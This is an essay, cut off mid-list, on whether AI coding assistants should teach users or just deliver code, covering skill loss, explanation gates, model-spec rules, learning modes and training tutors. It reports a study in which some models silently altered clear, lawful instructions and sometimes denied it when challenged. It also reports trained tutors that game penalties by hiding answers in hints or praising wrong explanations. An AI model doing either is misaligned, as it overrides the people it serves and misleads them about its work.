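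Lenharo also says that AI degrades software engineers' abilities, but the evidence given is Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which tested how people learn something new and so can't show that anybody lost an existing skill. The evidence that experienced programmers lose skills still comes mostly from interviews and comparisons with other professions. A proper test would have experienced programmers audit faulty code before and after a period of using agents, and would include a group that used agents much less.

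### How much practice, and whether drills could supply it

These studies don't show how many hours of practice it takes to keep the skill. More than ten years without practice was too long for the accountants. The experienced Norwegian doctors suffered no lasting harm from several months of using AI, with about 180 assisted procedures each. The quarterly minimums for reactor operators and airline pilots fall between the two. An employer could start there, test its auditors on planted faults every few months, and increase the practice if scores fell. Beginners need more than a few hours each quarter because they have to build the skill first.

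This evidence doesn't show that the practice has to come from the assistant people use at work. Drills have the advantage that they can include faults developers rarely meet. A developer might use an agent for a year without seeing a missing `await`, but could practise finding one every month in drills.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) shows that such exercises are easy to produce in large numbers. Students in an introductory C course asked an AI model for code. If its program passed a set of hidden tests, the model wrote up to five faulty versions, and the student received the first one that still ran but failed a test. As a result, students usually couldn't finish by rewording their request and had to repair the code.

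In 2,636 sessions, 917 students edited the code directly more often, and succeeded on the next attempt more often, after planted faults than after faults caused by their own badly worded requests. They described the exercise as useful practice in reading and debugging. Unlike the students in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' trial, who found planted errors frustrating, these students were warned that the code would probably contain mistakes, and repairing it was part of the assignment. But Pădurean and colleagues didn't test whether anyone became better at finding faults later, or in other programs.

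Auditors would need a harder version, because the students could see which test had failed, which told them that something was wrong and gave them a clue to where. Auditors have to suspect a fault without that help. Some of the programs in a drill should therefore be correct, and the score should count false alarms as well as catches, or people could pass by objecting to everything. The faults should also resemble the ones AI makes. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, found that AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive than human-written code but had more high-risk security vulnerabilities. The models they tested are out of date, so a company would do better to collect faults from its own agents' recent work.

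Drills won't teach an engineer how the company's own payment system behaves unless somebody builds the drills from that system. They would also do little about inattention, because people try harder when they know they are being tested. If its developers agreed that it might happen on any day, a company could occasionally plant a fault in the ordinary review queue and remove it before the merge. That would measure whether people were really reading the code, though it would cause some annoyance and waste some time.

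A simpler approach could help with both skill and attention. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. Reviewers would then search the whole code change instead of the lines the AI had marked, and they could compare the two lists and see at once what they had missed. In the experiment, starting from the AI's review saved no time, so having reviewers write their own comments first might add very little time.

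## User choice, the cost in time, and what AI companies' rules and products do

Whether a gate or a drill works is a separate question from who should decide to use it. Teaching takes time from people who may only have wanted the code, and other people may get much of the benefit.

### The case for simply delivering

Adults are entitled to choose which skills they learn. A biologist who asks for a script to rename two thousand image files probably wants to spend the time on biology rather than on learning to code, and that seems reasonable. An assistant usually has little information about how much time people have, what they already know or what else they are trying to learn, so its guess about what would be good for them will often be worse than their own.

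Even people who care about programming want just the result most of the time. A developer who is learning asynchronous code this week won't want a lesson on date formats as well.

Withholding code also sends people to other tools, as happened with some students in the trials of hints. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives companies that build products on OpenAI's models broad freedom to restrict users, on the theory that companies that restrict them too much will lose customers. The users who least wanted to learn would be the first to leave a strict coding assistant, and many of those who stayed would have asked for explanations anyway.

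The weak point in this case is that beginners may not know what they are giving up, so they may not be able to choose well. Sankaranarayanan cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. AI improved their work on tasks it could do well, but made them 19 percentage points less likely to be right on a task beyond its abilities. The consultants had no reliable way to tell in advance which tasks AI could do well. Similarly, someone who has never heard of promises in programming can't judge whether they are worth learning about.

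But if people lack information, that only justifies informing them. The assistant could give the user the enrolment function with one sentence saying that the page depends on undoing the enrolment if the server refuses it, and offer to explain how. This takes a few seconds to read and lets the user decide whether to hear the explanation.

### Would people approve of the restraint later?

Paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good, is easier to defend if they would approve on reflection. People often do approve of a strict coach, or a music teacher who made them practise scales. The gate trial gives this defence some support. The gate annoyed most of its users at first, but most of those who repaired the fault said the gate had helped.

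That is weaker evidence than it seems, because they gave this answer just after a test in which the gate had proved useful. In ordinary work the program might never break, or might break a year later, and they would remember mainly the interruptions. They could also credit the gate with a successful repair and still not want to use it again. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study knew that the agent had left them with a weaker understanding, yet they still preferred it for future tasks. At least some of the preference for finished code therefore remains after a fair amount of reflection.

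A better way to find out what people endorse is to let them decide beforehand. A developer could switch on a gate for anything that touches payments and make it take a day to switch off. The gate would be just as annoying later in the week, but the developer would have chosen it. Nobody seems to have tested this with a coding assistant. If many developers chose this setting and kept it for months, that would be much stronger evidence than a survey at the end of a two-hour session.

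### When a gate saves more time than it takes

Some of the disagreement is about time. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, the gate added 16.4 minutes to building time and raised by 38.5 percentage points the share of participants who could later repair the program without AI.

Let *p* be the chance that the user will have to make such a repair, and *L* the time lost if they fail. On average, the gate saves 0.385 × *p* × *L*. It therefore pays for itself in time when:

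*p* × *L* > 16.4 / 0.385 ≈ 43 minutes

If there is a 5% chance of needing the repair, the time lost to failure must be more than about 14 hours. At a 50% chance, losing an hour and a half is enough. At 1%, the loss has to be about 71 hours, or nearly two working weeks.

The 5% is only an illustration. *p* is the chance that the user must fix the program alone, perhaps because the AI service is down, or because the agents have tried several times and keep making it worse. It is easy to overestimate because it is lower than the chance that the program will break, since another agent could usually fix it. A failure might lead to an afternoon of complaints if the program is a page that enrols students in courses, but could easily take up hundreds of hours if it is a payment system.

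The calculation makes several other assumptions:

- The benefit lasts until the program breaks. The trial tested people immediately, and if half of the benefit had faded by then, the 14 hours would become 28.
- The user is like the people in the trial, who were new to React. An experienced developer would be more likely to manage the repair without the gate and so would gain less from it.
- Time is the only cost. Annoyance counts for nothing, and so does the risk that people switch to another tool.
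- Nothing that people learn at the gate helps them with any other program. If some of it does, the gate pays off sooner, and for a beginner with a long career ahead this could outweigh everything else.

The trial was also small, and the rough 95% interval for the benefit runs from 14 to 63 points. Across that range, a failure with a 5% chance of happening would have to waste between about 9 and 39 hours to justify the extra time.

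The time the gate takes is easier to change than its benefit. Participants met the gate 6.6 times on average, so each encounter took about two and a half minutes. If the question about enrolment produced all of the benefit, asking only that question would lower the threshold from 43 minutes to about 6.5. At a 5% chance of failure, a failure would then have to waste just over two hours to justify the question. This assumption is generous, since nobody knows in advance which part of a program will break. Still, an assistant could save more time by choosing its questions well than by making each one slightly quicker.

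### Who should pay when others benefit

The argument from oversight is about harm to people other than the user. A shortage of people who can audit code harms customers whose payments fail and companies that can't find anyone to investigate. Preventing harm to others isn't paternalism, so the argument applies even if every user would rather be given the code than taught.

Suppose a failed repair takes two hours of the developer's time and 38 hours of everybody else's, and there is a 5% chance of needing the repair. On average, the gate then saves the developer a little over two minutes but takes 16, a net loss of 14 minutes, so a developer thinking only of their own time will switch it off. The gate also saves the others about 44 minutes on average, so everyone together is half an hour better off with it.

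This is a reason for somebody other than the developer to pay for the time. It isn't yet a reason for an assistant to take that time from the developer by asking unwanted questions. An employer can count the 16 minutes as working time and allow for them when judging how much somebody has finished. It also knows who will be responsible for the payment system next year, whereas an assistant that taught everybody would take the same time from the biologist renaming images. An employer can also choose the cheapest method, which might be a monthly drill.

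However, employers may spend too little on this training. A developer who learns to audit asynchronous code can take that skill to a competitor, which benefits without having paid for the training. The economist Gary Becker made this point about general job skills in the 1960s. By this reasoning, schools, professional bodies or governments should pay for skills that are useful everywhere, while employers have good reason to pay for training on their own systems.

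Regulators can also require the practice, as they do in aviation. The rule about recent takeoffs and landings applies to pilots, and airlines have to arrange their schedules and simulators around it. Autopilots aren't designed to enforce the rule by switching off when a pilot is short of practice.

The best argument for teaching through the assistant is that it reaches people whom no employer or school teaches, such as freelancers and volunteers who maintain open-source code. It is also available when a real example comes up. This is a good reason for AI companies to build teaching features and for public bodies to help fund them, but it doesn't require forcing anyone to use them. If one company forced its users to, it would mostly lose them to competitors, so a government that wanted compulsory teaching would have to require it of every assistant on the market.

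AI companies have a much stronger duty to make sure their own engineers understand the code they approve than to make sure their customers do. Those engineers approve code that trains and monitors powerful models, and a mistake in it can affect many people outside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI could require their staff to explain such code without requiring the same of customers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

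Each of the two companies publishes a document about how it wants its models to behave. Both documents favour delivering code when somebody just asks for it, but allow teaching.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should consider what users immediately ask for, their deeper goals, their right to make their own decisions and, without being paternalistic, their long-term wellbeing. Several of the examples are about programming. While fixing one bug, Claude should mention any others it notices, but it doesn't have to fix them. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then try to do it the user's way.

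Their test for reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. They recognise that some people who ask for help with code want to learn to write it and others may not. So a plain request for the enrolment function should get the complete function, perhaps with a sentence about refused requests. Someone who mentions a JavaScript exam on Friday should get more explanation and perhaps less code, because a finished answer would work against their stated goal.

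It is hardest to decide whether to teach a junior developer who gives no hint of wanting to learn. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, so Claude has to work out what such a person would want. They also warn that a model trained on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help even when that doesn't serve the person, might learn to put protecting itself above the person's needs. A rule to teach in every conversation could similarly produce a model that puts teaching above the user's deadline.

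OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. "Understand" could be read as an instruction to teach, and "choose" as an instruction to let users decide whether they want to be taught. However, OpenAI calls a different value, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach.

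*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that comes closer to settling the matter. Under that passage, the model should consider how users might respond if they saw consequences they have overlooked or had longer to think, and it can raise these things with them. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. When a user asks for code, this seems to allow the model to mention that they may have trouble maintaining the function without understanding `await`, but not to withhold the function because it predicts they would later be grateful.

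The same passage warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". A model that withheld code because it thought the world needed more auditors would come close to doing that.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. The example of an angry email that a user might regret sending is easy, since pointing out the risk takes a moment and most people would be glad of it. It is harder to say how often a model should remind a junior developer that they learn little from being given finished code. One reminder is useful, but the developer will stop reading them if the model keeps repeating them.

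The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec used a request for code to explain why a model needs defaults. Without further guidance, the model could respond with a detailed explanation or with just code that runs. OpenAI wanted a predictable default that users and developers could override. The 2026 version drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer. This is convenient, but someone who always skips the explanations may stop getting them, even when they need one.

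#### The rules let employers and schools insist

Both companies give considerable authority to the businesses that build products on their models. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, these businesses' instructions outrank the user's, and Mowshowitz found this essentially unchanged in 2026. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect businesses' reasonable product decisions without demanding a justification. A university could therefore set up a tutor that never gives complete solutions, and students couldn't remove the restriction just by asking. An employer could do the same for new staff working on authentication code.

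It is sensible that the organisation can require learning and the model can't impose it on its own initiative, because the organisation will benefit from the learning and can make time for it.

Anyone who has an assistant withhold code should also have it say so. *Open problems with Claude's constitution* quotes Anthropic's rule that Claude must either help as well as it can or make clear where it isn't doing so, although it needn't give its reasons. An assistant would comply if it left the `catch` block blank and marked the gap, but not if it quietly left out the code for undoing an enrolment so that the user would learn from the ghost course.

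Models don't follow such rules reliably. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms or updating an internal programming interface. The study counted how often the models weakened or changed an instruction without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's changes, Claude admitted to substituting its own judgement in about three quarters of cases. In another 20%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats.

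The gap between Claude and the other models was widest in law, human resources, healthcare and finance, so it may be smaller for code. Softening a contract term also differs from turning a request into a lesson. Still, models that already change clear requests without saying so shouldn't have much freedom to decide what users ought to learn.

### The learning modes on offer

The big AI companies have mostly approached teaching by adding modes that users can switch on. The main ones came out in 2025, and the table describes them as they were at launch.

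| Product | What changes | Who turns it on | How to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Explanatory style | The agent does the whole task and adds short notes on why it made particular choices | The user | Choose another style |
| Claude Code, Learning style | As above, but the agent also leaves small pieces of code for the user to write, and marks each gap with a comment | The user | Choose another style |
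| ChatGPT study mode | Guiding questions, hints and quick checks of understanding come before answers | The user | Switch it off, even in the middle of a conversation |
| Gemini Guided Learning | The model works through a topic step by step, with questions, diagrams and quizzes | The user | Return to an ordinary chat |
| GitHub Copilot | No separate mode. GitHub's guide for learners suggests switching off automatic completions and saving an instruction to act as a tutor | The user | Delete the instruction and restore completions |

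Only the Claude Code styles belong to a coding agent, and they are also the closest to the designs that learning research supports. The Explanatory style delivers code with an explanation, which users can ignore. The Learning style is a form of scaffolding. In the enrolment example, the agent might build the page and leave the user to write the code for when the server refuses a request. This exercise is worth a few minutes if the user has to make a decision, but it teaches nothing if they can copy the line above.

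Study mode and Guided Learning are mainly for students. Both rely on questions, which can frustrate people who don't know enough to answer them, and neither is designed for someone working on a large codebase while a customer waits. When study mode launched, OpenAI gave parents and schools no way to lock it on, so a student who wanted the answer could switch it off and ask again.

The Guided Learning trial in Sierra Leone shows how much the setting matters. Students used a mode that anyone can leave in seconds, but teachers had planned lessons around it and were in the room. The classroom kept students in the mode, which the product alone does not do. A company could do something similar by giving new developers two hours a week to work on real tasks in the Learning style, with a senior colleague to discuss the results.

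### Opt-in, default or compulsory

Opt-in teaching respects people's choices and takes no time from those who don't want it. It works best for professionals who know which skills they lack, and about half of the agent users Wu and colleagues surveyed already chose to work without an agent when they wanted to learn or practise. It works less well for beginners, who may never open the settings menu. It also does little about a shortage of auditors if most people who opt in would have learned anyway.

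Making teaching the default would reach more people, because many never change a setting. The drawbacks would depend on the kind of teaching. If every new user of a coding agent started in a mode that left gaps in the code, most would be annoyed and some would leave before finding out how to turn it off. They would tolerate a short explanation or a single optional question much more easily, but they might skip it automatically. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission requests, and they would soon respond just as automatically to a question that appeared after every change. A default question should therefore be rare and concern something that would cause serious problems if misunderstood.

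A default could also depend on people's stated goals. When people first install a coding assistant, they could choose between getting better at programming, just getting working software, and learning some things but not others. This would take ten seconds and replace guesses about their goals. They could change their answer for each project, since a developer may want to learn one system thoroughly but not another.

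Compulsory teaching is defensible only when whoever imposes it has authority over the work and a good reason to use that authority. A university can require students to write code themselves because the exercise is meant to teach them. A bank can require an engineer to explain a change to its payment system before merging it. An AI company has no comparable authority over a customer who wants an app for a football team.

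Even when someone has that authority, people can comply without learning. One participant with the explanation gate mostly repeated what the code was called or what they had asked for, finished a reasonable program and then failed the repair task. An employer can make empty or borrowed answers less likely by having a colleague ask the question in person, though that takes two people's time.

The employer also has to let developers finish less work. If the bank requires explanations but still expects the same number of changes each week, developers will rush through the questions, and the bank will have records of explanations from people who may not understand the code.

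## Training an assistant to teach

An assistant's default behaviour depends largely on what its developers reward in training, and the usual rewards favour delivering code. A rater picks the better of two answers, or a program runs the finished code against tests. Both judge the assistant's work before the user has to fix something alone, which is when the benefit of teaching appears.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives two reasons why language models answer when they could teach. Much of the text in the models' initial training consists of questions followed by answers. Later training on human ratings usually scores one reply at a time, which penalises a model for asking a question that helps only several turns later. Developers of coding agents mostly measure progress by completed tasks, as Balepur and colleagues point out, but task completion was a poor guide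 to comprehension in their experiment.

More of the usual ratings probably wouldn't help an assistant learn to teach. Companies use these ratings to build a reward model, which replaces human raters during training by predicting which answer people would prefer. *MathTutorBench* (2025), a test for mathematics tutors, found that leading reward models were only slightly better than chance at picking the preferred teaching reply. A reward model trained on people's judgements of teaching did much better, so models can learn this preference if someone collects those judgements.

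Another option is to delay the rating. *RLHS* (2025), which concerns chatbots that advise people on decisions, proposes simulating the consequences of the advice before asking for feedback. For the enrolment function, a rater would first watch the server reject a request and the user try to work out why the course has vanished. An answer that looked perfect at first might then get a lower score.

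### Telling a model to teach

The cheapest method is to put instructions before the conversation, such as a rule to give hints but never the solution. The trouble is that every reply is another chance to break the rule. Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2026), in *SocraticRepair*, had GPT-4o tutor simulated students who were debugging Python. It gave the solution away too early in 7.4% of its replies, which sounds tolerable. But conversations averaged five rounds, and a third of them contained a leak. That is about what one would expect if each reply carried the same independent risk:

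1 − (1 − 0.0743)⁵ ≈ 0.32

A tutor can break even a strict rule against giving answers. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, gave 131 adults three different tutors for Python tasks. One was supposed to only ask questions, but it gave the full answer in about one session in six.

Newer models follow such instructions much better. In Macina and colleagues' tests on 494 mathematics problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro handed over the solution in 5% of conversations, although the same model was also the judge. Detailed instructions help too. Claude Opus 4.8's score for avoiding excessive help rose from 0.67 to 0.97 out of 1 when its prompt included the marking scheme. A smaller model that Macina and colleagues had specially trained scored 0.86. For a company that already has a leading model, any other method therefore has to outperform a good prompt.

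*LearnLM* (2024) describes how Google trained its models to follow teaching instructions more reliably. Each training conversation began with its own instruction describing the teaching in that conversation. Raters then judged how well the model's replies followed the instruction, and further training rewarded the replies they preferred. Adding this second stage worked significantly better than imitating examples alone. Vague instructions were counterproductive because the model learned to ignore them.

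Google mixed this material into Gemini's ordinary training so that the model wouldn't lose its other abilities. It let the teacher or developer choose the teaching style, since what suits one classroom may be wrong in another. Education experts preferred the resulting model to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Gemini model it came from. They judged conversations in which other experts played learners, so the comparison measured how good the teaching looked to experts. A year later, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* provided evidence from real pupils.

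### Rewarding a correct next answer

To reward what students do, a developer needs students, and training takes more conversations than real ones could supply. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, used a model that predicts whether a student will answer the tutor's next question correctly. They collected several possible replies at each point in existing mathematics conversations and scored each one:

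score = λ × predicted chance of a correct answer + (1 − λ) × teaching quality

GPT-4o rated teaching quality against a list of criteria, such as finding the student's mistake and withholding the answer. With λ at 0.5, the two parts of the score counted equally. Two replies whose scores differed by more than 0.1 became a training example, and training made the tutor more likely to give the better reply and less likely to give the worse one.

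Students had a predicted 65% chance of answering the trained tutor's questions correctly, compared with 49% for GPT-4o's, mainly because the trained tutor asked easier questions. The teaching quality of the two was about the same. In one problem, a shopkeeper buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and told the student to recalculate the total, while the trained tutor asked what $50 divided by 2 is. The predicted chance of a correct answer was 59% after GPT-4o's reply and 84% after the trained tutor's.

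Breaking a problem into manageable steps is often good teaching, but a correct next answer is weak evidence of learning, since almost anyone can halve 50 without understanding the problem. A coding assistant trained this way might ask which word makes a JavaScript function wait, get the right answer, and never check whether the user could handle a refused request. Scarlatos and colleagues didn't test the tutor on real students, which they call their most important limitation.

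### Practising on a simulated student

Reinforcement learning lets a model try many approaches and makes the ones that score well more likely. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, applied it to whole tutoring conversations. Their simulated student was a small language model that often got the mathematics wrong by itself, so it didn't have to pretend to be confused. Training worked as follows:

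1. The tutor and the simulated student discuss a problem for up to 16 turns.
2. The student then attempts the problem several times. The share of correct attempts is *r*ₛₒₗ.
3. Judge models check whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it was helpful. If they all accept the conversation, *r*ₚₑ𝒹 is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. The program compares eight conversations about the same problem and makes the tutor more likely to behave as it did in the better ones.

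The reward for a conversation is:

*r* = *r*ₛₒₗ + (*r*ₚₑ𝒹 − 1) × λ

The reward for a conversation is the student's score, minus λ if the conversation is rejected. Suppose the student would get half its attempts right after a good hint and all of them right after being told the answer. If the hint is accepted and the answer is rejected, their rewards are 0.5 and 1 − λ, so the hint gets the higher reward only if λ is above 0.5.

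| Tutor | Gain in problems solved | Conversations that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with a tutoring prompt | 33.1 points | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

With λ at 0, the reward depended only on the student's success, and it produced a tutor that gave away the answer three times as often as before. A larger penalty mostly reduced this, though the share went back up to 18.4% at λ = 1. LearnLM almost never gave away the answer, but its students barely improved, so a tutor can also hold back too much.

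Training a model to teach needn't make it much worse at the subject. The tutor trained by reinforcement learning with a strict penalty lost 1.8 points on a standard mathematics test, while one trained to imitate accepted conversations lost 9.4. Such losses matter for a coding assistant because good teaching would not make up for worse code.

The gains in the table exaggerate learning, because the student retried the same problem with the tutor's messages still in view. Macina and colleagues instead give the student a new problem that needs the same method, and show it only its own side of the conversation. For asynchronous code, a similar test could give the student a slow payment form and only its own earlier messages about enrolment.

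They expected that this alone might not stop the tutor from handing over the solution, and it didn't. Without a separate penalty, the tutor did so in 61% of conversations, and the student improved just as much as with better teaching. The reward was the same whether the student worked out the method or copied it, so training didn't discourage copying. Two strict checks, on accuracy and on not handing over the solution, reduced the figure to 31% in that small model. This comparison used a single training run per version, but it shows that testing for later skill doesn't automatically produce a tutor that makes people think.

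After the same training, 21.8% of the tutor's moves asked the student to justify an answer, up from 9.0%, although the reward did not explicitly include this. The training also eliminated requests for the student to work independently. The benefits of such requests appear over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one, so the reward did not encourage the tutor to reduce its help over time. A reward for coding assistants would therefore have to cover a series of tasks, probably spread over weeks.

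### Tutors and assistants for code

Code has an advantage over mathematics because a program can run the student's work. Kopytskyi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,213 artificial conversations about faulty Python programs. Each conversation followed a teaching plan and ended only when the student's code passed its tests and the student had shown that they understood every point in the plan. A student who passed the tests by guessing that the code needed `await` would still have to explain it.

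The trained tutor gave the solution away too early in 12.6% of conversations, compared with 33.3% for GPT-4o, even though the tutor's conversations were longer. It also asked better questions, but was slightly less accurate. Planning was the bigger problem, since 41 of the 52 usable teaching plans it wrote contained a technical error. Teaching an auditor something false is worse than teaching them nothing, so a small tutor like this needs a stronger model to write or check its plans.

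Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, instead trained a completion assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. The assistant only has to estimate how predictable the next piece of code is, without guessing what the programmer wants.

For each training example, they cut a finished program at a random point and had a language model estimate the probability of the code that followed. They kept the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write that much and then stop. In the version they tested on people, the threshold was 1 in 16. Adding code lowers the total probability, but routine code lowers it only slightly, so the assistant can write long stretches of routine code and stops soon after several continuations become plausible.

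Eighteen people tried the trained assistant and an untrained one on Python problems, without knowing which was which. The untrained one suggested up to 20 tokens at a time. 78% of the participants said they would rather use the trained one. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long. This suggests that an assistant can hold back without annoying people if it still does the tedious part.

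Ellis and colleagues measured preference and use, not learning. Unpredictable code also isn't always the code that matters. Most programmers would write `await` before `saveEnrolment`, so the assistant would fill it in and the user might never think about it. It's harder to predict what the page should do after a refusal, since it could remove the course, try again or show a message. The method would probably leave that choice to the user, which would help keep them involved in design but wouldn't teach them how promises work.

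No published method seems to train a full coding agent on what its users can later do alone. Balepur and colleagues propose training agents for task completion and users' understanding together, and rewarding readable code. They warn that an agent could learn to score well on readability without making the code easier to understand.

### How much weight learning needs

The trial of the explanation gate provides numbers for a simple version of such a reward. Let *w* be the weight on what the user can later do without AI:

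reward = (1 − *w*) × task score + *w* × later unassisted score

In Sankaranarayanan's trial, free use of AI scored 0.924 on the task and 0.231 on the later repair, and the gate scored 0.891 and 0.615. The gate therefore earns the higher reward when:

0.891(1 − *w*) + 0.615*w* > 0.924(1 − *w*) + 0.231*w*

0.417*w* > 0.033

*w* > 0.08

Ordinary training sets *w*, the weight on later skill, to 0, so free use scores higher. But even setting *w* to 0.1 would reverse the result, because the gate lowered program quality so little. Given the rough interval of 14 to 63 points for the gate's benefit, the threshold for *w* would be between 0.05 and 0.19.

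This leaves out the user's time. The gate took 16.4 minutes longer, and if the reward subtracts *c* for every minute, the condition becomes:

*w* > (0.033 + 16.4*c*) / 0.417

| Charge per minute | Weight on later skill at which the gate wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.005 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | 0.87 |

A penalty of 0.01 per minute treats a minute of the user's time as worth one percentage point of the task score. At that penalty, the gate is worthwhile only if later skill counts for almost as much as the finished program. Above about 0.023 per minute, the gate isn't worthwhile however much weight later skill gets. A single well-chosen question that takes two and a half minutes would need a weight of only 0.14 at the 0.01 penalty, if it kept the gate's whole benefit.

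A company can't work out what *w* should be from the arithmetic. The two scores have different units, as in the formula for epistemic debt, so *w* also has to convert one into the other. The right value also depends on what a later failure would cost.

A reward based on a group's average later score would also train the assistant to question everyone alike. If the reward used each user's own later score, the assistant could learn that questions help some people and waste the time of others.

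### How trained teaching goes wrong

A tutor penalised for giving answers may learn to hide them in hints. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues saw tutors with little or no penalty ask questions such as "2+3=?", which leave the student nothing to work out. A coding tutor might similarly ask what would happen if the user put `await` before `saveEnrolment`. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) uses a five-point scale that gives such leading questions at most a middling mark. This is more sensible than searching the reply for forbidden words. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) penalises a science tutor for using key terms before the student does. If `await` were a key term, a coding tutor could avoid the penalty by describing the word in detail, and a beginner who had never seen it would have no way to discover it.

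The same tutor earns a reward when its reply demands a higher level of thinking than the student's message, on a scale from remembering to creating. In a coding assistant, that could lead to pointless quizzing. A developer who asks whether `catch` takes brackets wants a yes or no, but the reward would favour a question about the principles of error handling. Penalising the time taken would help, as would letting the assistant stop asking questions.

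Hou and colleagues built a tutor that does stop asking questions. It starts with a question about one decision in the program, gives more help each time the learner fails to use what it has offered, and eventually makes the decision itself and moves on. Once the learner uses the help, the tutor returns to the lightest kind. People found it less frustrating than the tutor that only asked questions, and it gave away the full answer in one session in sixteen. These comparisons covered effort and frustration, so they don't show that people learned more.

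An assistant can also learn to praise weak explanations, since people may rate it more highly when it agrees with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that two of three collections of human ratings often reward replies that validate the user, while the third often penalises them. Even if raters reward agreement correctly, because most of the claims in the data are right, the model may learn to agree in general. An assistant running an explanation gate would then accept "it saves the course" as an account of what happens when the server refuses. Macina and colleagues guard against this by failing any conversation in which the tutor confirms a student's mistake. *PEARL* (2026) rewards emotional support along with correctness and good teaching, which is reasonable as long as encouragement can't make up for a wrong verdict.

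Finally, a tutor trained on one simulated student may learn little that works with others. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and Macina and colleagues both used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the student. When Macina and colleagues tested a tutor from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' earlier project, it gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for the model it was trained from. Their test may have counted more replies as giving the answer away, but most of the earlier improvement had disappeared. More encouragingly, Macina and colleagues' own tutors did improve on tests with other students and judges.

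More varied simulated students should help. *PEARL* varies the student's knowledge, habits of thought and ability to learn, and *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners* (2026) is about simulated students for programming. But varied students can still be unrealistic. In Kopytskyi and colleagues' conversations, the student was randomly made confused or correct at each turn, whereas a person who misunderstands how promises work will probably keep misunderstanding them until something changes.

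### Working out whether the user wants to learn

Someone who writes "courses disappear after a reload, fix it" could be a student working on an exercise or an engineer dealing with an outage. The best replies to these two people are quite different, so an assistant trained to teach needs some way to decide when to teach.

Training can present the same request in different settings and reward a different reply in each. Google's method already does this, since the instruction at the start determines how the model should teach. Given the finding about vague instructions, telling a model to "help users learn where appropriate" will probably achieve little unless the training examples show when teaching is appropriate.

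Macina and colleagues' tutor shows the opposite risk. Instructions that greatly changed how the untrained model taught had little effect on the trained one, because the habit of teaching had become part of the model. That's convenient in a tutor but could be a nuisance in a general coding assistant, where users also need to be able to turn the teaching off. Nobody reported testing whether they could.

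The conversation also gives clues, though more about what the user knows than about what the user wants. An engineer who writes "take the course off the schedule if the save fails" has already answered a question the assistant might have asked. Hou and colleagues found that their tutor could safely reduce its help when the learner's message addressed the decision under discussion, even without much depth. But learners often didn't answer the tutor's questions, and silence could mean they were stuck, busy or uninterested.

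Withholding code from someone who needs it can do more harm than giving it to someone who wanted to learn. The learner can still ask for an explanation, but delaying the engineer in the outage may affect thousands of customers. The assistant should therefore be allowed to use evidence from the conversation to teach less than the user, school or employer asked for, but never to withhold more.

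## Measuring whether an assistant preserves understanding

A company that has trained an assistant to teach still has to find out whether users learn anything. It can score the assistant's replies, try the assistant on simulated students, or test real people. Scoring replies is by far the cheapest, and most researchers do only that. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutors and found that 77 judged the quality of the teaching. Only ten measured what people learned, and one of those met the paper's standard for learning that lasts or carries over to new material. Some of the 88 never set out to measure learning, but even among the 62 that gave their tutor an explicit teaching strategy, only ten measured it.

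### Scoring the assistant's replies

The usual tests of coding models don't measure teaching. *From Execution to Education* (2026) points out that HumanEval and SWE-bench check whether the finished code works. An assistant that writes a correct enrolment function therefore gets full marks even if the user doesn't understand it.

HumanAgencyBench has a section on whether assistants encourage learning. To build it, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, had GPT-4.1 write 3,000 requests and kept 500 good and varied ones. In each, a user asks about something they are studying and wants guidance without being told the answer. Another model, o3, gives each reply 10 points and then makes deductions, stopping at zero:

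- 7 points for giving the final answer
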